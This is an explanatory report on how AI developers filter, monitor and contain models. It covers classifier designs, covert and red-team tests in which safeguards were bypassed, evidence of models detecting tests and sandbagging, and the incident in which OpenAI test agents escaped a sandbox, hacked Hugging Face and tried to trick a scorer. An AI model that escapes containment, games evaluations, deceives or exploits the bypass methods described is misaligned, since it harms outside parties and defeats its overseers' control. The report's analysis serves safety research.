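*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described two ways past the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text so that the input classifier did not recognise it. He could also have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question, did not flag it. Two attacks that combined these methods lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent, so an attacker who gets past the filter may get worse advice. The researchers still took the attacks seriously, because the difference between the two scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

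Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the question. A phrase that means nothing alone may be obviously dangerous when read with the request that produced it. This classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than the older pair.

To save money, the researchers had a cheap classifier check all traffic and pass anything suspicious to an expensive one, which made the final decision. Because an alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can make the first stage very sensitive. In this version, about 10 per cent of traffic reached the second stage.

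They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that for Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights are public, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

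A single odd word can easily trigger a probe, so Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. The company also gives most weight to the parts of a conversation where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for correctly treating the polite opening of a harmful conversation as harmless.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

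final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two parts work better together than alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic tried the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system runs in the background without changing what users receive.

| Anthropic's design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
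|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

In 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, people attacking the final system found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack answered all eight at that level. They found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the design that follows a low-compute check with a high-compute one. These counts are too small to show that the final design is stronger.

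The cost saving is much clearer. If the older design added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, as the usable version did in 2025, the final one would add less than 1 per cent. The reduction in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

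### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed its own probes for Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes use activations from a layer near the middle of the model and examine only the user's prompt, whereas Anthropic's also cover the answer. Google has used the findings in probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

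Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens, such as a large codebase with one harmful request in the middle. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt dilutes the scores of the few harmful tokens, and it missed 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. Using only the highest scores causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts.

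The probe that the researchers chose for further experiments takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage can then stand out anywhere in the prompt, but a single odd token has less effect. This probe missed 3 per cent of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts, although Google had trained it only on shorter ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

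Google also combines the probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system passes requests with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only the uncertain cases to Flash. Sending Flash about 8 per cent of prompts produced a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed about a quarter of attacks that developed gradually over several messages, and about 42 per cent of those that another model had rewritten as a story. They say that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting. Their main tests concern cyberattacks, so the results don't show how well Google's filters would handle the man's question about a virus.

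### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's monitors for biology also work in stages, but the first stage checks the topic rather than harmfulness. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI describes a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines it. A student's question about photosynthesis would therefore reach the second stage and should pass there.

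A first stage that looks for biology questions has an advantage over one that searches for attacks. A user may hide why he wants to grow a virus, but his question still gets a closer check if it is recognisably about biology. He has a better chance of avoiding that check if he can make the question look like something else. OpenAI also has to pay for a careful check of all biology traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

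OpenAI has kept biology safeguards on its later models as their abilities have grown. It treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest, and adapted the safeguards to each one. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined the largest of the three before its release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes classifiers that block questions they flag as potentially hazardous. These classifiers operate at the level of the API, the interface through which other software uses the model.

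The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models again count as High in biology. OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and in response it changed what the models refuse. To prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, OpenAI is also developing four scenarios of how such a model could lead to harm.

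Refusal training can evidently get weaker from one model to the next, even at a company that is trying to improve it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested without the biology classifiers, that rarely refused to help with evading screening. Earlier models tested without the classifiers had refused more often. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with all the public product's safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer, and OpenAI closed it before release.

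### False alarms and the pressure to loosen a filter

Most of a good classifier's alarms can be false because almost all chatbot users are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

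| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the requests the classifier flags are harmful, so if the service refuses them all, it turns away about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

A second classifier can considerably reduce the number of false alarms. If it examines only the flagged requests, clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and confirms 95 per cent of the true ones, about 500 false alarms and 90 true ones remain. The service now refuses a twentieth as many harmless requests, but it misses ten harmful ones instead of five.

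False alarms can also fall mostly on a small group of users, which the average doesn't show. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests are about biology and all 10,000 false alarms fall on them, the first classifier refuses one biology question in ten. A virologist may find the service useless even if a novelist never notices the filter. The published tests show the same tendency on a smaller scale. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more false alarms for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic. Google's chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7 per cent of legitimate questions about computer security that resembled attacks.

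This puts a company under commercial pressure to loosen the filter. In the invented example, suppose the company raises the first classifier's threshold, so that false alarms fall from 10,000 to 5,000 and the classifier catches 90 harmful requests instead of 95. Thousands of customers now get answers instead of refusals they would have complained about. The company hears complaints about a strict filter every day, but nobody complains about the five additional harmful requests the classifier misses, and the company may not learn of them unless somebody is hurt.

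Some loosening is unavoidable, since a filter as strict as Anthropic's prototype would make a product unusable. For its usable version in 2025, Anthropic set limits on false alarms and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

In setting the threshold for its probes, Google gives a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as a percentage point of missed attacks. This is less lopsided than it looks, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. On the invented service, one percentage point is about 100,000 harmless requests but only one harmful request, so one missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false alarms. That seems more than enough for a stolen password and much too low for a virus that could start a pandemic.

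### Customers and subjects outside the filters

A company can also use tiered access, which gives vetted customers fewer restrictions than the public. A vaccine researcher and someone else asking about a virus may type the same words, so no classifier could tell them apart by the words alone. Checking who they are and what they are working on might distinguish them.

OpenAI uses this arrangement most visibly in cybersecurity. In November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only selected customers of an access programme called Daybreak Red could use it at first, and that other approved customers in the programme were to follow over the next weeks. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which the browser's maker,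 Mozilla, rated as highly serious and could then begin to fix. A filter that blocked all such work would have blocked this defensive use along with criminal ones.

Customers approved for trusted access still face limits. In the passages of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI restricts this access to the approved field and use, continues to monitor these customers and still restricts the most dangerous help. A security firm should therefore not be able to use its approval to ask about biological viruses. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a separate form of trust-based access for biology among the safeguards for its life sciences model.

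Tiered access relies less on the classifier and more on the people who vet customers. Those people can also make mistakes, and anyone who steals a vetted account gets the customer's privileges, at least until someone notices.

A service may also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A student whose question was flagged by mistake still gets a basic explanation, and the man with the virus question gets an answer from a model that cannot supply the expert detail. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. A small, cheap model does not necessarily lack it, and OpenAI treats Luna, which is small and cheap, as High in biology.

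Developers choose what their filters cover. Anthropic's two published sets of classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would not cover a request for help with a fraudulent email, so Anthropic would have to stop it another way, such as through refusal training. The final design from January 2026 protected one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other models need their own probes because their activations differ. Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed it to relax its safeguards for vetted users.

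The probe in Google's published design examines only prompts, not answers. Kramár and colleagues call probes for answers an important next step. OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only for customers with separate approval for Daybreak Red, a smaller group than before.

Outside testers get the widest exemption from safeguards. SecureBio worked with one unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards in either the model or the system around it. Testers need such a version to find out what the model could do for someone who got past every filter.

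## How safeguards are tested and how often they fail

Defeating a safeguard once proves that it can be done, but no number of failed attacks can rule it out. How much a test shows depends on who attacked the safeguard, what they knew about it and what they counted as success.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. A developer can do this before release, with full knowledge of how the safeguard works, and can repeat the same attacks on every new version. OpenAI found through such repeated tests that its GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones. But the developer also chooses the attacks and decides how much to publish.

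A bug bounty pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic offered one for the prototype of its classifiers. Bounties bring in people with ideas the company's staff have not had, and they give a rough measure of how much work a jailbreak takes. They are less informative about people who would rather use a jailbreak than report it.

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test models in cooperation with developers. Governments can supply experts in weapons and intelligence, whom few companies employ. CyberScoop reports that government red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for Claude that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic considered it so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. The company concluded that government testers can find more sophisticated flaws with deeper access to its systems.

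In the summer of 2025, rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests, including jailbreak tests, on each other's public models. OpenAI described the exercise as the first of its kind. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, but each company used tests it had designed for its own models.

In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four outside groups that will work with its internal data and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. thezvi praised the choice of groups but thought their access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The groups' initial work covers models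 during training and internal use, so it will add little to what is known about the filters on public chatbots.

In a covert test, the company does not know that anyone is testing. The testers get the same service as any other customer, including whatever filters the company has switched on that day, so the test can reveal that the company is running weaker safeguards than it describes. But the testers see only the answers, so they often cannot tell which safeguard failed.

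### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out inquiries for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks on American targets without telling the chatbots' developers. GAO published the findings on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study requested by Senator Maggie Hassan.

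GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk. It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to kill many people and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer products at the time.

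The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted information and suspended accounts. They bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked what they could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the chatbots' plans largely viable. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

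MeriTalk reports that the investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. When OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from, GAO referred to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the chatbots' material included inaccurate maps and that GAO did not test every instruction.

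Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. Measuring how much a chatbot adds would mean giving the same task to people who have only a search engine and comparing the results. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its study. The missing baseline weakens one of GAO's headline claims, that the platforms turned existing information into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months", because GAO had not measured how long its investigators would have needed without a chatbot.

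The test was also very small. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. Four successes in four attempts would happen about one time in twenty even if each attempt had only a 47 per cent chance of working.

GAO and the companies also counted failures differently. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh of GAO said one company reviewed more than 300 of the agency's prompts and found that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators wanted. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. OpenAI said that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed fell short of its policies, a failure rate of less than 1 per cent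 by its own standard.

Both counts can be correct. OpenAI's measures how often a safeguard fails per request, and GAO's whether a persistent person eventually gets past it. GAO's count is more relevant when an attacker has hours to plan, because the attacker can ignore the refusals and use the answers.

OpenAI also replayed the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, and FedScoop reports that it refused the prompts behind the three responses that had broken OpenAI's policies. This is evidence of improvement, but OpenAI ran the check itself and GAO did not verify it. A replay is also easier to withstand than an attack by a live investigator, who will try something else after a refusal. GAO would have to repeat its 12-hour test on Astra to find out whether the model would have withstood it.

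The other companies also said that they had improved their products since the spring. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that its moderation differs between customers and that the paid American accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but an attacker in the United States could buy the same subscription. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Keeping the prompts secret stops other people from copying the attack, but it also makes the weaknesses harder to fix unless GAO shares the prompts privately with the companies.

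One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault, but the removals did not stop the investigators from getting what they wanted.

The 12 hours in GAO's test don't contradict the thousands of hours that Anthropic's bounty hunters spent without finding a universal jailbreak, because neither of GAO's scenarios is among the subjects that Anthropic's published classifiers cover. The bounty hunters also needed one method for all their questions, while the investigators could use a different trick for each piece of a plan. GAO's result is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards on popular chatbots failed against a determined user in spring 2026, but weak evidence about the filters companies have built for the deadliest subjects.

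### Why two layers are not always better than one

In its reply to GAO, Anthropic said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker can defeat any single one, so it uses several. How much this helps depends on whether the later safeguards catch what the earlier ones miss. For three layers, the chance that a harmful request gets through is:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that both failed)

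Suppose two filters each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the second also misses 5 per cent of what got past the first, so 0.25 per cent of harmful requests get through both. But if the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, because the same kinds of request tend to get past both, 3 per cent get through. The second filter still reduces failures from 5 per cent to 3, but that is twelve times the rate you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

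Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relation for two layers with a correlation, ρ:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of the two layers. When ρ is 0, the layers fail independently, and the rate at which both fail is the product of *p*₁ and *p*₂. In the example above, a ρ of about 0.58 raises that rate from 0.25 to 3 per cent.

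Engineers have met this problem before in multi-version programming, where separate teams write a program for the same task in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safeguards on AI agents, cites John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested whether such mistakes were independent and found that they were not.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much the requests a model refuses overlap with those its monitors catch. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing but ranged from blunt to indirect. Google's Gemma-4-31B had eight chances to answer each version, and it answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne graded the answers against the original requests and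 found that most answers were harmful.

Karne then ran the requests through seven monitors, including four text classifiers that anyone can download. Each was set to flag 1 per cent of harmless conversations. All four classifiers did worse on the requests that the model answered than on those it refused:

| Text classifier | Missed, of indirect requests the model refused | Missed, of indirect requests the model answered |
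|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 37% | 45% |
| WildGuard | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 96% |

A classifier adds no protection when it flags a request that the model would have refused anyway, so the right-hand column is the one that matters. Qwen3Guard missed 60 per cent of all the indirect requests, and the model answered 53 per cent. Multiplying these rates suggests that 32 per cent would get past both, but about 39 per cent did.

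Combining monitors hardly helped. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best single monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. No pair did better at the same rate when a request was flagged if either monitor flagged it. When the two scores were averaged instead, only one pair did better, letting through 133. All seven monitors together let through 184, because each had to be made less sensitive to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1 per cent.

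Karne attributes the overlap to a mistake shared by the model and the monitors, which both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of requests unchanged but shifted the Qwen3Guard classifier's internal activations towards those that blunt wording produces. The classifier had flagged 26 per cent of the indirect requests that the model answered, and after the shift it flagged all of them. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone had nearly the same effect, so the classifier was reacting largely to tone.

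Training can reduce the problem. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three kinds of wording. It then caught 89 per cent of the indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24 per cent in the same test. But it also flagged about 9 per cent of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer program, up from 0.4 per cent.

These monitors checked only the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier also examines the answer, where harm may be much easier to see, and Karne did not test that kind of safeguard. The requests were single messages in English, and the main results come from two models. The study shows that multiplying separate failure rates can give a badly wrong result, but it does not give the failure rate of any company's product.

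Alotaibi and Ahmed studied whether safeguards fail on the same tasks under deliberate attack. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak refusal training. A program given information about each safeguard searched for ways past it on 100 harmful tasks, and they ran the search three times. Excluding the strongest safeguard, the correlation in attack success between any two of the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so when the program got past one safeguard on a task, it usually got past another on the same task.

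Differences in task difficulty accounted for 71 per cent of this association, so it is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it first appears. When the researchers ran the attack three times with no safeguard, the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, because some tasks were easier to get the model to do, with or without a safeguard. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation than that. The researchers could not attribute the overlap to how any two safeguards work, but they do not conclude that the safeguards are independent.

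The study also corrects its earlier version, which said safeguards failed on the same inputs, although the attack program had written different prompts for each safeguard. Karne cites that earlier version as evidence that layers can fail together. Karne's own result does not depend on it, because the model and every monitor in Karne's study received the same requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's clearest finding is that only one of the seven safeguards they tested gave much protection. Without any safeguard, 74 per cent of attacks succeeded. A classifier with 8 billion parameters cut this to 3 per cent, another safeguard cut it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no measurable difference. All seven together would have given little more protection than the classifier alone. A different kind of attack program, using a thirtieth of the computing effort, got 19 per cent of its attacks past that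 classifier.

The same study compared predictions based on single safeguards with the results of attacks on the whole set. The predictions were too optimistic wherever the data were good enough to tell. They also underestimated false alarms. The full set refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60 per cent. A company therefore has to attack all its safeguards at once to find out how well they work together.

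### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and it blocks them all. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is not much above 1 per cent, but they cannot rule out 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if a safeguard blocks all *n* attempts, its failure rate could still be about 3/*n*. To show in this way that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need to make about three million attempts and see every one blocked.

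If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the service suspends him after ten attempts, his chance drops to about 10 per cent. Quick suspension can therefore reduce the risk as much as a better filter, at least against people who cannot easily open another account. In GAO's test, the suspension came too late to have this effect.

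A large test of Anthropic's newest published classifier design found one serious weakness, a rate of 5 per million attempts. Because that estimate rests on a single discovery, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24 per million.

All these figures depend on the attempts being independent and resembling what a real attacker would do, which is rarely true. Three hundred versions of one trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 300. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one filter blocked all 100 prompts from one type of attack and none of the 100 from another, so its perfect score on the first type gave no information about the second. Attackers also learn from refusals. Once someone finds a jailbreak that works, they and anyone they share it with can expect to succeed more than 1 per cent of the time.

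### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if the model detects that the scenario looks artificial and changes its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters less for a separate classifier, which only labels text, than for a model whose own refusals or good behaviour are the safeguard.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models not to deceive their users. The share of tests in which the models secretly withheld or distorted information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But OpenAI cautions in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted these results. The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning, as The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains. Deception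 increased when they removed the thought that this was a test and decreased when they added it, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

The ability to recognise tests has since spread. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports research in which Chinese models went, within a few months, from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic has also warned that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous abilities, and that its tests might not catch this. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company suggests that a misaligned model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or to get less monitoring. The model would then look too weak to need stronger safeguards.

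In December 2026, newspapers reported that OpenAI had admitted its models detect tests and adjust their answers. The admission comes from OpenAI's post that month, *How we measure alignment*, which relies on a study OpenAI had published a month earlier. The study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models respond to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the test.

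Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points more often in real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, than in the test. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases. They also did so in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases, so they sometimes mistake real work for a test.

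A model's view of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings respected them 61 per cent of the time. Models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material did so only 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because a genuine warning can look like such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen also found that simply telling models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

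On this evidence, a safety test can make a model look worse than it is. The study covers only six models from one company, and it could match test cases with real ones only approximately. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for comparing models even though its failure rates were wrong.

A small outside experiment in the same month gave a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement has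 no effect. However, a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the test's purpose, and the two studies used different models. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the tools that the original agent used. Small inconsistencies in the imitation can still reveal that it is a test, and newer models are better at spotting them. OpenAI also monitors its models during real work, where there is no test to recognise. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers do not find out what the model would have done next.

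## Safeguards on AI agents and inside the developers

Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards and run it in a closed environment to learn what it would do if nothing stopped it. In July 2026, one such environment at OpenAI failed. AI agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and, without any user asking them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. To prevent harm that an agent causes by itself, the developer has to limit what the agent can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it in time.

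### How developers contain and watch agents

A sandbox is hard to seal completely because agents need some outside access to do much work. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) describes the sandboxes the company used before July. Each run had its own isolated environment with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the network connection separately. Many tasks need extra software, so the company kept copies of software packages on an internal server, where agents could get them without using the internet. Some agents could also read web pages through a controlled cache. These exceptions made the agents more useful but also gave them something to attack.

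Permissions determine which tools, logins and data an agent may use. An agent that fixes bugs in one program doesn't need permission to start a training run. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Google describes software that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. They are particularly concerned about computing power, because an agent that obtained enough of it could keep running without anyone knowing. Practice varies a good deal, and Anthropic reports that it runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes.

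A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the record of an agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, the notes the agent writes before acting. METR found that access to these notes raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent. As with misuse classifiers, developers often check most activity with monitors that are cheap to run and keep the best ones for riskier work. Many monitors read the record only after the agent has acted, when the damage may already be done.

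When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether it is genuine and whether to stop the run. Software can pause the run while that person decides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the replay tested known failures, which are easier to catch than new ones.

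Security around the weights has to stop thieves and, increasingly, agents already inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR saw internal models and confidential information, but any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently, and they could redact confidential facts about themselves.

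### Why developers test with safeguards off

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. With the usual classifiers on, a low score could mean either that the model could not do the tasks or that the classifiers blocked it. OpenAI therefore switches the classifiers off to measure the model's full ability, and uses the result to decide what safeguards a public version needs. It also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow.

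Such a test needs a stronger sandbox than ordinary work does, because the developer has removed a layer that would normally block hacking and then told the model to hack. A model that hacks better than its predecessors may also be better at escaping. The sandbox has to contain a model whose hacking ability nobody has measured yet, even if one part of the sandbox fails.

The classifiers were missing because the test had to measure the model's ability, but some safeguards can stay on during such a test. A monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person does not change the score unless that person stops the run. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were still absent, because the company had used them mainly on internal programming work.

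OpenAI's products have more protection than its research models had. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents taking the ExploitGym test the instructions and surrounding software of Codex. This could reduce attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, a customer's agent is much less likely to attack outside systems. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and they provide little evidence about the safety of research models that run without these measures.

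### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were trying to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's trials, and some of those 198 may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written notes was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and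 GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 per cent.

OpenAI had switched the classifiers off on purpose. The sandbox was in place and gave the agents no direct internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in the server that held the software packages and got out through it. Agents could also leave messages for one another on that server, so their sandboxes were no longer fully separate.

Nothing was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that good coverage of one category of work can leave gaps in another, as it did with these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

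Other alarms did go off, and people responded to them:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, a second alarm followed after the agents' activity had crashed the package server. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew about.
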